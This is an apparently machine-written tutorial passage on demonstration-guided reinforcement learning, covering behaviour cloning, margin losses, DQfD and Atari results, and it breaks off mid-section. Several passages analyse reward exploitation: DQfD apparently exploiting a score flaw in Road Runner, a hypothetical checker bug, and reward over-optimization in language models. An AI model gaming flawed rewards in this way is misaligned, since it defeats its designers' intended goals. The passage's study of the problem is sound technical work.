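# Demonstration-guided reinforcement learning: how expert demonstrations shape rewards and constrain policies

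## What demonstrations add to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program or a robot) learns a task by trial and error. It receives a number, the reward, after it acts, and training makes the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. In demonstration-guided reinforcement learning, the agent also learns from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person or controller, the demonstrator, doing the task. A demonstration can be the states and actions of a robot arm that a person steered with a joystick, a sequence of body poses with no record of the forces that produced them, or a written answer to a prompt. Ramirez, Yu and Perrusquia (2021), in *Model-free reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations*, place the field at the intersection of reinforcement learning and imitation learning, the study of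 how to copy a demonstrator. A well-known related system is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved on them by reinforcement learning.

### A task that random play almost never solves

In an example task, an agent makes ten choices in a row, each among four actions, one of which is right. It receives a reward of 1 at the end if all ten choices were right, and 0 otherwise.

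The state is whatever the agent has to go on when it chooses, which here means its choices so far. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives each action $a$ a probability in state $s$. The return is the sum of the rewards in one attempt, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With only ten steps, we don't need a discount, so we set $\gamma = 1$ and the return is either 1 or 0. The states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next together form a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

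An agent that picks at random succeeds once in $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ tries on average, so after a million tries it has about a 61% chance of having succeeded at least once. Until it succeeds, every return is zero, and the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

Value functions quantify the difficulty. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. If the agent acts at random, the value after nine right choices is 1/4. At the start, the right action has a $Q$ of $4^{-9}$, about 0.000004, and the three wrong ones have 0. The agent would have to detect that difference to get its first choice right.

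The task is hard because the agent gets no reward after each right choice, not because the task is long. With such rewards, the agent could learn the steps one at a time, with at most four tries for each, and finish within forty tries. But demonstrating a task is often easier than designing a reward for each step, which Hussein, Gaber and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning*, describe as difficult because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially even in simple tasks.

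Here a single demonstration holds ten state-action pairs, and an agent that repeats the actions succeeds on its first attempt. Without the demonstration, each failed attempt rules out only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences. Even if the recording is missing the last three choices, only $4^3 = 64$ sequences remain.

### Where copying falls short

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which needs no reward. It trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, as one would train a classifier on labelled pictures. The usual loss is $-\sum \ln \pi(a \mid s)$ over the demonstrated state-action pairs, which falls as the policy gives the demonstrated actions more probability.

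In the ten-choice task, a lookup table copies the demonstrator perfectly. A robot or a language model meets far too many states for a lookup table, so its clone must generalize and will sometimes be wrong. A clone that errs on 5% of its choices gets ten in a row right with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. A mistake that is not fatal still leaves the clone in a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to follow and is likely to err again.

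*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the standard bound on this compounding error. If a clone errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on the demonstrator's own states, the task has $T$ steps, and each step has a cost of at most 1, then the clone's total cost can exceed the demonstrator's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$. This is because a first mistake at step $t$ can, at worst, lead to the maximum cost at every step from $t$ to the end, so the expected extra cost is at most about $\varepsilon(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1)$, which is less than $T^2\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

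Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act, asks the demonstrator for the right action in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. The learner's shortfall relative to the demonstrator then grows in proportion to $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the shortfall if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When mistakes are easy to recover from, $u$ is small and the shortfall grows linearly with $T$. In the ten-choice task, however, $u$ is as large as possible, because nobody can rescue an attempt after a wrong choice. DAgger also requires the demonstrator to stay available throughout training.

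How far compounding errors can be avoided is still somewhat disputed and depends on the assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can beat quadratic growth, even if it can query the demonstrator during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the shortfall in return from plain cloning grows only linearly with the length of the task if the learner uses the logarithmic loss, the demonstrator is deterministic, the policy class can represent the demonstrator exactly, and one set of parameters serves all steps. Under these conditions, the shortfall does not grow at all if the total reward stays within a fixed range. Quadratic growth returns when the learner needs a separate policy for every step, so the two results are compatible. It can also return when the demonstrator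 acts partly at random. In the 2024 paper's tests on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode.

For continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies, the worst case is much worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct systems in which disturbances die away on their own, yet the errors of a smooth, deterministic clone exceed its errors on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The construction uses two systems that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations, and a policy that copies the demonstrator well must destabilize one of them. In their simulation, a standard clone ended up further off course than random control inputs did. Policies that commit to several actions at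 a time fared better, and in theory demonstrations that cover a wide range of states should also help. These systems were built to be hard, and the two-legged walker evidently isn't one of them, although its actions are also continuous. The risk of compounding error therefore depends on the task, the data and the form of the policy, and good engineering can greatly reduce it.

Cloning's other shortcoming is harder to fix. It has no signal for doing better than the demonstrator, because its loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the demonstrator exactly. A clone can beat a demonstrator whose mistakes are random, since choosing the most common action in each state filters them out, but it cannot detect a mistake that the demonstrator makes every time. Suppose the one recording of the ten-choice task contains a single wrong choice. The clone copies the mistake and always scores 0. An agent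 that also receives the reward can start from the recording and vary one choice at a time. There are ten places where the mistake might be and three alternatives at each, so it succeeds within 30 tries. Learning from the reward alone takes about a million tries.

### Four settings that share their data

Several fields learn from recorded behaviour, and they differ in what else the learner has.

| Setting | Recorded data | Task reward | Trial and error |
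|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Demonstrations | None | None in behaviour cloning; some methods use it |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Behaviour of any quality | Yes, in the recordings | None |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | None; the learner infers one | Often, to train on the inferred reward |
| Demonstration-guided reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | Yes | Yes |

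The task reward is the signal for how well the task went, before a method adds anything to it. Hussein and colleagues define a demonstration as a state paired with the action taken there, and an experience as a record that also includes the reward and the next state. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the attempt to estimate the reward function from the teacher's examples.

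Given the faulty recording, imitation learning repeats the mistake. Offline reinforcement learning has the zero at the end of the record as evidence that something went wrong, but it cannot try the 30 alternatives. Inverse reinforcement learning, if it assumes the demonstrator is competent, infers a reward under which the wrong choice was right. Only demonstration-guided reinforcement learning can both start from the recording and find the error.

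Papers use these names less consistently than the table suggests. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) criticises the interchangeable use of "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstrations" for methods with different assumptions. It reserves "learning from demonstrations" for methods that derive a reward from recorded states alone, which excludes behaviour cloning. When reading an unfamiliar paper, checking what the learner receives is safer than relying on the label.

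### Measuring how far a policy is from the demonstrator

Many methods need a number for the distance between the agent's behaviour and the demonstrator's. Two quantities do most of this work.

The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the third choice of the ten, after two right ones, is discounted by $0.9^2 = 0.81$. A perfect demonstrator always reaches that state and picks the right action, so its occupancy measure for that state and action is 0.81. Random play reaches the state one time in 16 and then picks the right action one time in four, so its measure is $0.81 \times \tfrac{1}{16} \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.013$. A policy's expected return is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ times the reward over all state-action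 pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under any reward that depends only on state and action, which makes the measure a natural thing to match when the demonstrator's goal is unknown.

The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares two probability distributions directly:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

If $p$ is a demonstrator who always picks the right action and $q$ is a random choice among four, the divergence is $1 \times \ln(1/0.25) \approx 1.39$. If $q$ is instead a clone that picks the right action 97% of the time, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.97) \approx 0.03$. The order matters because if $p$ is random play and $q$ is the demonstrator, the divergence is infinite, since random play takes actions that the demonstrator never takes. Cloning with the logarithmic loss minimizes the divergence from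 demonstrator to policy. A penalty on the divergence from policy to demonstrator most heavily penalizes an agent that does things the demonstrator would almost never do.

### Three troubles, and where demonstrations enter

The first reason to use demonstrations is that rewards can be too rare to find without them, as in the ten-choice task. Language models that act over many steps now have the same problem. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) describes several recent methods that mix expert records into reinforcement learning because the models seldom reach a reward on their own.

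A second reason to use demonstrations is that experience is scarce. Even when rewards are frequent, a real robot cannot practise for millions of attempts. Ramirez and colleagues describe the field's purpose as making better use of limited data.

The third problem is a reward that unwanted behaviour can maximize. Suppose the program that checks the ten choices has a bug and also gives the reward when the agent takes the fourth action ten times in a row. The reward does not favour the intended solution over this one, but the demonstration does. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, note that roboticists have used demonstrations in this way to keep movements realistic and to stop an agent from overfitting to its simulator. They study reward over-optimization in language models, where text gets worse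 as its score from an imperfect reward rises.

The surveys sort the methods differently. Ramirez and colleagues first separate demonstrations that exist before training from those that arrive during it, when the agent asks for help. They divide the methods that use existing demonstrations into those that steer exploration towards demonstrated behaviour, those that add terms to the training objective, those that start attempts from demonstrated states, and a smaller group that reasons about cause and effect. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023), which also covers planning, separates offline uses of demonstrations from online ones. Methods can also be grouped by where demonstrations enter training: through the value function, the policy update (including the states from which attempts begin), a penalty for departing from a model of the demonstrator, the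 reward, or the score that the agent tries to reach. The last is reward calibration, in which the agent aims for the score a demonstration receives instead of the highest score available.

For each of these mechanisms, we can ask whether it changes which policy is best under the training objective, and what happens when the demonstrations or the reward are flawed.

A fixed penalty $c$ for each choice that departs from the recording can preserve the demonstrator's mistakes as well as rule out exploits. If the recording contains one wrong choice, the corrected sequence earns $1 - c$ and the faithful copy earns 0, so any penalty above 1 makes copying the mistake the best policy. If the recording is correct but the checking program has a bug, the intended solution earns 1 and an exploit of the bug earns 1 minus $c$ for every departure, so any penalty above 0 rules out the exploit.

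## Demonstrations in value learning: pre-training, margins and replay

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the future reward to expect from each action in a given state, and take the action with the highest estimate rather than storing a separate policy. If recordings of a competent demonstrator could supply good initial estimates, the agent would not have to find its first reward by chance. An early attempt to do this, in 1996, gained very little, and much of the later work fixes the problem it exposed.

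### A pendulum and a robot arm

In *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal compared using demonstrations to initialize three parts of a learner: the value function, the policy, and a model of the dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. One task was to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The motor has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build momentum, but too much momentum carries it past the top. The learner started with five demonstrations of successful swing-ups. Schaal measured how long the pendulum stayed in the upper half of its circle during each 60-second trial and counted more than 45 seconds as good.

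An agent whose policy was initialized from the five recorded demonstrations could pump the pendulum up right away, but it took as long as an agent without demonstrations to learn to balance it at the top. Initializing the value function from the demonstrations did not speed up learning. Initializing the model helped only when Schaal also used the model for practice, running five simulated trials after every real one. The agent then succeeded within two to three trials. Simulated practice also sped up learning for the agent without demonstrations, so the demonstrations account for only part of the improvement.

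Schaal then had a robot arm balance a pole. A person stood in front of the robot's two cameras and balanced a pole for 30 seconds. The robot learned a model of how the pole moves from that recording and balanced the pole in a single trial. Without the demonstration, it needed 10 to 20 trials. The method worked with quite different poles and with demonstrations from various people in the laboratory. Copying the person's policy was riskier, because people rely partly on internal state that cameras can't record, and a policy fitted only to what the cameras see can easily be unstable.

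Schaal attributes the weak results with value functions to poor coverage. The value of a state depends on everything that could follow from it, so a learner can estimate values correctly only after exploring most of the states and actions, and five recordings cover few of them. A model of the dynamics is easier to learn because every recorded step is a complete training example, with the state and action as the input and the next state as the target. The recordings contain no such targets for values, so the learner has to compute them from its own estimates, which keep changing as it trains.

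The exception in Schaal's experiments fits this explanation. When a pole on a cart starts nearly upright, the system behaves almost linearly, and its Q-function is then a quadratic in five variables, with only 15 coefficients. The learner extracted a workable policy from a 30-second demonstration and made it practically optimal in about two minutes of practice, without ever dropping the pole.

### What goes wrong with untried actions

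Most value learning rests on the Bellman equation, which the best possible value function $Q^*$ satisfies:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action is the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Q-learning computes this sum from its current estimates and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the result, called the target. The difference between the target and the current estimate $Q(s,a)$ is the temporal-difference error.

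Suppose we train a network this way on one correct recording of the ten-choice task. The recording contains only one action per state, so the network's estimates for the other three depend on its random starting weights and on how it generalizes. Say that one untried action at the sixth choice has an estimate of 1.7, although no attempt can earn more than 1. The target for the right action at the fifth choice is then $0 + 1.7$. Later updates carry the 1.7 back to the fourth choice, the third and so on, and at the sixth choice the agent chooses the untried action over the demonstrated one. An agent that practises would try the action, receive 0 and correct the estimate, but an agent that trains only on recordings never corrects it.

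### The margin loss

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*, added a condition that holds the untried actions down. In every demonstrated state, the value of the demonstrator's action must exceed the value of each alternative by a fixed margin. Demonstrators make mistakes, so the learner may violate the condition at a cost, which is the margin loss:

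$$J_E(Q) = \max_a \left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E, a)\right] - Q(s, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, and $l$ is zero for that action and equals the margin for all others. Researchers in imitation learning already used this loss. Piot and colleagues combined it with the Bellman equation, so the learner fits the rewards and the demonstrator's choices at once.

If the estimates are 2.0 for the demonstrator's action and 2.5 for another, and the margin is 0.8, the maximum is $2.5 + 0.8 = 3.3$ and the loss is $3.3 - 2.0 = 1.3$. Training on this loss alone raises the first estimate and lowers the second until the first exceeds the second by 0.8, for example at 2.65 and 1.85. The loss is then zero and no longer changes the estimates, whereas the logarithmic loss of behaviour cloning keeps pushing the policy towards certainty.

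Whether the margin loss changes the best policy depends on how much it weighs against the rewards. Suppose the demonstrator's action is really worth 2.0 and the alternative is really worth 2.5, so that the demonstrator is making a mistake. Let training minimize the squared error of both estimates, counted $w$ times, plus the margin loss, counted $\lambda$ times. As long as the loss is above zero, the best fit is

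$$Q(s,a_E) = 2.0 + \frac{\lambda}{2w}, \qquad Q(s,a) = 2.5 - \frac{\lambda}{2w}$$

With equal weights, the estimates are 2.5 for the demonstrator's action and 2.0 for the better one. The two values have been swapped, so the agent copies the mistake. If the agent has four times as much reward data for that state ($w = 4$), the estimates are 2.125 and 2.375, and the agent corrects the mistake. In general, the agent copies the demonstrator's mistake if $\lambda/w$ is greater than the true difference in value between the two actions.

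The margin loss can also distort values when the demonstrator is right. If the true values of the demonstrated action and the next-best action are 2.0 and 1.9, and the margin is 0.8, correct estimates still incur a loss of 0.7, so training pushes them too far apart. The ranking of actions in that state doesn't change, but the inflated value feeds into the targets for earlier states.

Kim, Farahmand and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, had built a similar condition into policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between estimating the values of its current policy and switching to the actions with the highest estimates. Piot and colleagues objected that the condition conflicts with estimating those values accurately. Early in training the current policy is poor, and its true values may well rank the demonstrator's action below another, so the condition forces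 an error into the estimate. They instead estimated the values of the best policy, for which a good demonstrator's actions should rank highest. The two methods did about equally well in their tests on 100 randomly generated decision problems. Their own method was clearly better on a highway driving simulator, but they attribute this to its use of decision trees, which select the few features that matter, whereas their version of Kim's method used a table of 3,645 values. The objection is sound in theory, but these experiments give little sign that it matters much in practice.

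Kim and colleagues also tested flawed demonstrators. In a simulation where the agent had to bring a car to a target speed and hold it there, 15 correct examples were enough for their method to beat both cloning and the same kind of reinforcement learning without the margin condition. When half of 100 examples were random actions, their method still performed well, while cloning did not. But they chose the weight on the demonstrations knowing how reliable each demonstrator was, setting it to 1 for the good one and 0.01 for the bad one. Anyone using a demonstrator of unknown quality would have to guess or tune the weight.

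They then taught a small wheeled robot to find its way around boxes and a couch from a single demonstration. After about 18 minutes of training, it reached the goal in 36.1 seconds on average, compared with 35.9 for the demonstration. Neither the robot that learned only from rewards nor the clone reached the goal. The first spent its time in irrelevant corners, and the second kept running into the couch. In this experiment, the researchers lowered the weight on the demonstration as the robot gathered its own experience, which by the calculation above gives the rewards increasing influence.

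### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) applied the margin loss to deep neural networks in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. Their algorithm, DQfD, extends the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes in the screen of an Atari video game and outputs a value for each joystick action. A DQN trains on samples from a replay buffer of past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It computes its targets with an older copy of the network so that the targets don't change with every update.

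DQfD first trains on the demonstrations alone, for 750,000 updates, before it plays at all. Each update minimizes a sum of four losses:

$$J = J_1 + J_{10} + J_E + 0.00001 \, J_W$$

$J_1$ is the squared temporal-difference error over one step. $J_{10}$ is the same error over ten steps, with a target that sums ten recorded rewards before adding an estimate. In the ten-choice task, the ten-step target for the first choice includes the final reward, which one-step updates would have to pass back through nine intermediate states. $J_E$ is the margin loss with a margin of 0.8. $J_W$ penalizes large network weights, because a network this size can easily memorize a few thousand transitions.

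Both the temporal-difference losses and the margin loss are needed. Without the margin loss, the temporal-difference losses would spread the made-up values of untried actions. The margin loss alone would rank the actions as the demonstrator does, but the values would be unrelated to future reward and would give reinforcement learning no useful starting point.

After pre-training, the agent starts to play and adds its own transitions to the buffer. When the buffer is full, new transitions replace the agent's old ones but never the demonstrations. The margin loss still applies only to the demonstrations.

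DQfD uses prioritized replay, which favours transitions with large temporal-difference errors. A transition's priority is the size of its error plus a small constant, and it is sampled in proportion to its priority raised to the power 0.4. The constant is 1.0 for demonstrations and 0.001 for the agent's own experience. DQfD therefore samples a demonstrated transition with zero error about 16 times as often as one of the agent's own with zero error, since $(1/0.001)^{0.4} \approx 16$. When both errors are 0.5, the ratio is only about 1.6. DQfD partly offsets the difference by giving oversampled transitions smaller updates. Because priorities depend on the errors, the share of demonstrations in the sampled data changes during training. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two games with very rare rewards, it rose as the agent reached new screens.

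### What the Atari results show

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games. One person played each game three to twelve times, yielding 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game, roughly a thousandth of what the agent later collected itself. The researchers compared DQfD with a behavior-cloned policy and with a strong DQN that used prioritized replay and ten-step targets but no demonstrations.

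DQfD's clearest gain came early in training, when it outperformed the ordinary agent on 41 of the 42 games during the first million steps. The ordinary agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also learned to beat the best demonstration in 14 games, which the clone never did.

The final scores are much less one-sided. Each agent's best stretch of three million steps, averaged over four runs, gives DQfD the higher score in 20 games and the ordinary agent in 22. The averages hide large differences in both directions, as these six games show:

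| Game | Human scores, worst to best | DQfD | Without demonstrations | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 to 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 to 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Hero | 35,155 to 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Road Runner | 8,400 to 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 | 8,795 |
| Gopher | 2,500 to 22,520 | 7,810 | 12,003 | 1,143 |
| Video Pinball | 8,409 to 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

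In Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns the first points by fetching a key in the starting room, which the ordinary agent almost never managed. DQfD made some progress but scored only about a seventh as much as the human player. In Private Eye, nearly all of DQfD's performance came from the demonstrations, since the clone, trained only to imitate them, scored slightly more. The demonstrations seem to have hurt DQfD in Video Pinball, where the ordinary agent scored three times as much as the best human game and DQfD stayed within the human range. The permanent margin loss is a plausible cause, but DQfD also differs from the ordinary agent in its pre-training and its penalty on network weights, and nobody ran the comparison that would separate their effects.

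DQfD set records on 11 games compared with previously published results, but in four of them (Alien, Asteroids, Battle Zone and Gravitar) the paper's own agent without demonstrations scored higher, so demonstrations can't be the reason for those records. Most of the other seven are games where random exploration rarely finds points or where the human player knew something the agent was slow to discover.

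Hester and colleagues ran ablations, removing one part of DQfD at a time, only on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Without the margin loss, the agent started much lower and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step loss hurt the start nearly as badly. They also compared DQfD with three earlier ways of using the same demonstrations. The first filled the replay buffer with demonstrations at the start and let new experience overwrite them. The second kept the demonstrations and mixed them into every batch, but had no imitation term. The third had an imitation term that used a logarithmic loss instead of the margin loss. DQfD beat all three, and the third did much better than the other two. This is decent evidence that adding the data was not enough by itself on these two games, though DQfD did well on both.

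### Road Runner and the score exploit

DQfD seems to have exploited a flaw in its reward in Road Runner, although another hope for demonstrations is that they will prevent this. Agents trained on this game's score usually exploit the flaw by collecting points in a way that looks very different from human play. The demonstrations were all human, and the best scored 20,200. DQfD led the ordinary agent for the first 36 million steps, then matched it at about 50,000 points. Hester and colleagues don't describe how DQfD was playing by then, but its score was two and a half times that of the best demonstration and almost equal to that of agents known to use the exploit.

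This is expected from the algorithm's design, because the margin loss only applies in states that the demonstrator visited. Everywhere else the agent follows the reward. In the ten-choice task, suppose the bug that rewards repeating the fourth action ten times gives a reward of 2, and the intended solution gives 1. If the recording starts with some other action, the margin loss opposes the exploit only at the first choice, because the demonstrator never reached the states where the remaining nine are made. At the first choice the exploit is worth 1 more than the intended action, so the agent prefers it whenever $\lambda/w$ is below 1, and $w$ grows with the agent's own experience.

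Road Runner had the smallest set of demonstrations of all 42 games, so this is a weak test. But more recordings of human play would not have covered the exploit if people don't play that way. DQfD can depart from the demonstrations when another strategy scores higher, which also let it beat the best human score in 14 games. It cannot distinguish a better strategy from an exploit, because both appear only as more reward than the demonstrator earned.

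### Worse demonstrators and fewer questions

The person who played for Hester and colleagues was consistent and often very good. Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, collected about 45 hours of play in five games from website visitors of every skill level. They trained a network on these recordings with the one-step loss and the margin loss, without letting it play, and then repeated the training on only the better episodes.

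Discarding the lower-scoring episodes mostly helped. In Q-Bert, the network scored 146 when it trained on all the data and 545 when it trained on the top 5% of episodes. In Ms. Pac-Man, the scores were 250 and 418. But in Space Invaders and Video Pinball, every version scored below random play. The network trained on all the Video Pinball data scored 8,823, compared with 30,368 for random play. The margin loss treats each recorded action as the one to prefer, whoever took it, and the recorded rewards evidently weren't enough for the network to tell good players from bad. An agent that went on to practise might have recovered, but these networks learned only from the recorded data.

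Good demonstrations take time to collect, and for much of a recorded game the choice of action hardly matters. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) lets the agent request the demonstrator's action only when the agent is more uncertain than it was in recent states, which avoids setting a fixed threshold for each game. The agent measures uncertainty either by the disagreement among several value estimates or by how much the estimates vary when the network's weights contain random noise. On four tasks, it learned faster than methods that received the same amount of demonstration passively, and it eventually outperformed the demonstrator. As with DAgger, the demonstrator must be available during training.

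### Robots without an imitation term

The margin loss needs a maximum over all actions, which is easy to compute for 18 joystick positions but difficult for continuous motor commands. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, left out this loss. They started from DDPG, which trains a critic network to estimate $Q(s,a)$ and an actor network to output an action and shift it in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. They put the demonstrations in the replay buffer before training and kept them there, with a bonus to their priority. The critic used a mix of one-step and longer targets, and both networks trained 40 times for every step the robot took.

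In the four tasks, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, a hard drive into a computer case, a flexible clip into a housing, or a cable into a socket. It earned 10 points when the part was in place and nothing otherwise. For each task, a person guided a real robot arm by the wrist to record 100 demonstrations of about five seconds each, which took 10 to 15 minutes.

In simulation, the agent with demonstrations and this all-or-nothing reward outperformed DDPG even when DDPG had a carefully tuned reward for getting closer to the goal. It usually needed a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrator. Cloning did poorly on every task. The advantage held on the hard-drive task, where the demonstrations were relatively poor. On the clip task, a single demonstration was enough, although it contained only one rewarded transition. In two runs on a physical robot, the method again learned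 faster than DDPG with its tuned reward.

Without an imitation term in the loss, demonstrations don't change the training objective. If the networks could represent every value exactly and had enough experience, the best policy would be the same with or without demonstrations. Real networks have limited capacity and fit the transitions they see most often, so the demonstrations still affect the result in practice. A bad demonstration is just more low-reward experience. It can waste updates, but no term in the loss trains the actor to copy it.

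This result is surprising given the Atari ablations, where replay without an imitation term did badly. One possible reason is that the insertion tasks last about 25 steps, so reward information has fewer steps to propagate back through than in an Atari game, which can run for thousands. Another is that DDPG's targets use the action the actor would take, which may give inaccurate value estimates for untried actions less influence than a maximum over all actions would. Both explanations are guesses, since Vecerik and colleagues did not test a version with an imitation term.

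### Harder exploration, and plain mixing

In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) returned to Atari with 128 copies of the agent playing in parallel. They simplified the treatment of demonstrations by dropping pre-training, filling a fixed 25% of every batch with demonstrations, and applying the margin loss only to the best recorded episode. The other recordings still contributed to the value estimates, so the agent could learn from the rewards in weaker games without imitating how they were played, which is sensible when demonstrators are uneven.

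Pohlen and colleagues made two further changes to how rewards are handled. These don't involve demonstrations, but they affect which policy is best. Hester and colleagues had compressed each reward to its logarithm, $\ln(1 + |r|)$ with the original sign, because very large rewards destabilize training. A reward of 25,000 becomes 10.1 and a reward of 10 becomes 2.4, so an agent would prefer five rewards of 10 to one of 25,000. Pohlen and colleagues compressed the values instead of the rewards, and proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged when the game has no randomness. They also raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, so a reward 300 steps away counts for 74% of its size instead of 5%. This matters in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be several hundred steps apart. To keep training stable with the higher discount factor, they added a loss penalizing updates that change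 the estimate of the next state's value.

With a deeper network, the agent matched or beat an average human player on 40 of 42 games and the expert demonstrator on 34. Pohlen and colleagues describe it as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. It also scored 3,997 points in Pitfall, where DQfD had scored far below the worst human game.

The version with demonstrations was built on Ape-X DQN, a parallel agent. Before the network was made deeper, Ape-X DQN scored at least as high on 28 of 42 games and had a higher median score, but it matched the average human on only 31 games, compared with 39 for the version with demonstrations. The two agents also differ in other ways, such as the discount factor, so we can't attribute the whole difference to demonstrations. Still, as with DQfD, demonstrations helped on games where the agent would otherwise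 fail and added little, or lowered scores, on games it could already learn.

DQfD's records did not last. In the same comparison, two agents trained without demonstrations scored at least as high as DQfD on most of the 42 games. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, did so on 31 games, and Ape-X DQN on 35. In 2020 Badia, Piot and colleagues presented Agent57, which beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set without demonstrations, partly through extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. Demonstrations are therefore not necessary even for Montezuma's Revenge if the agent can play for an enormous number of steps, which a physical robot cannot do.

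Later work took on tasks where better exploration alone still failed. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Paine, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2019) introduced eight simulated tasks with rare rewards and a limited view of the surroundings. Starting conditions also vary widely between attempts, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing one recorded path. The paper's agent, which combined demonstration replay with a network that has memory, solved several tasks on which competing methods had not succeeded once in tens of billions of steps.

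Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, simplified the method furthest. They fill half of each batch with old data and half with new, without pre-training or an imitation term. The old data can be expert demonstrations or many mediocre attempts. To control the values of untried actions, they use layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network and limits how extreme its estimates can become away from the data. They reported improvements of up to 2.5 times over earlier methods. The margin loss kept the values of untried actions down by ranking the demonstrator's action first, even when that action was a mistake. Layer normalization limits these values without reference to the demonstrator, which makes mediocre data much safer to use. But nothing in the objective then favours the demonstrator's way of doing the task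 over an exploit that scores higher.

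## Imitation terms in the policy update, and episodes that start from demonstrated states

Unlike DQfD, many algorithms, including those commonly used to train language models, keep a separate policy and adjust it directly. Demonstrations can then shape the policy through an imitation term in its update. They can also supply the states from which the agent starts its episodes.

### A cloning term in the policy gradient

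Policy-gradient methods let the agent act for a while and then move the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ points towards parameters that make the action more likely. Each update therefore makes actions that did better than average more likely and those that did worse less likely.

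In the ten-choice task, the estimated advantages are all zero until the agent first succeeds, and so is the update. A behaviour-cloning term over the demonstrations $D$, with weight $w$, gets it moving:

$$g_{\text{aug}} = g + w \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The cloning term pushes the policy towards the demonstrated actions even if the agent has never found a reward, but it also keeps pushing after the agent has learned the task. Suppose the demonstration contains one mistake, and the agent has learned the correct sequence but still repeats the mistake with probability $p$. Its expected return is $1 - p$ and the cloning term adds $w \ln p$, so the sum is highest at $p = w$. With a weight of 0.1, the agent makes the mistake in 10% of its attempts however long it trains, and with a weight of 1 or more it makes the mistake every time. A fixed weight therefore changes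 which policy is best, unless the demonstrator acted optimally.

### A weight that shrinks to zero

One remedy is to reduce $w$ during training. If it starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 5% per update, it falls below 0.001 after 90 updates. The best policy then repeats the mistake less than once in a thousand attempts.

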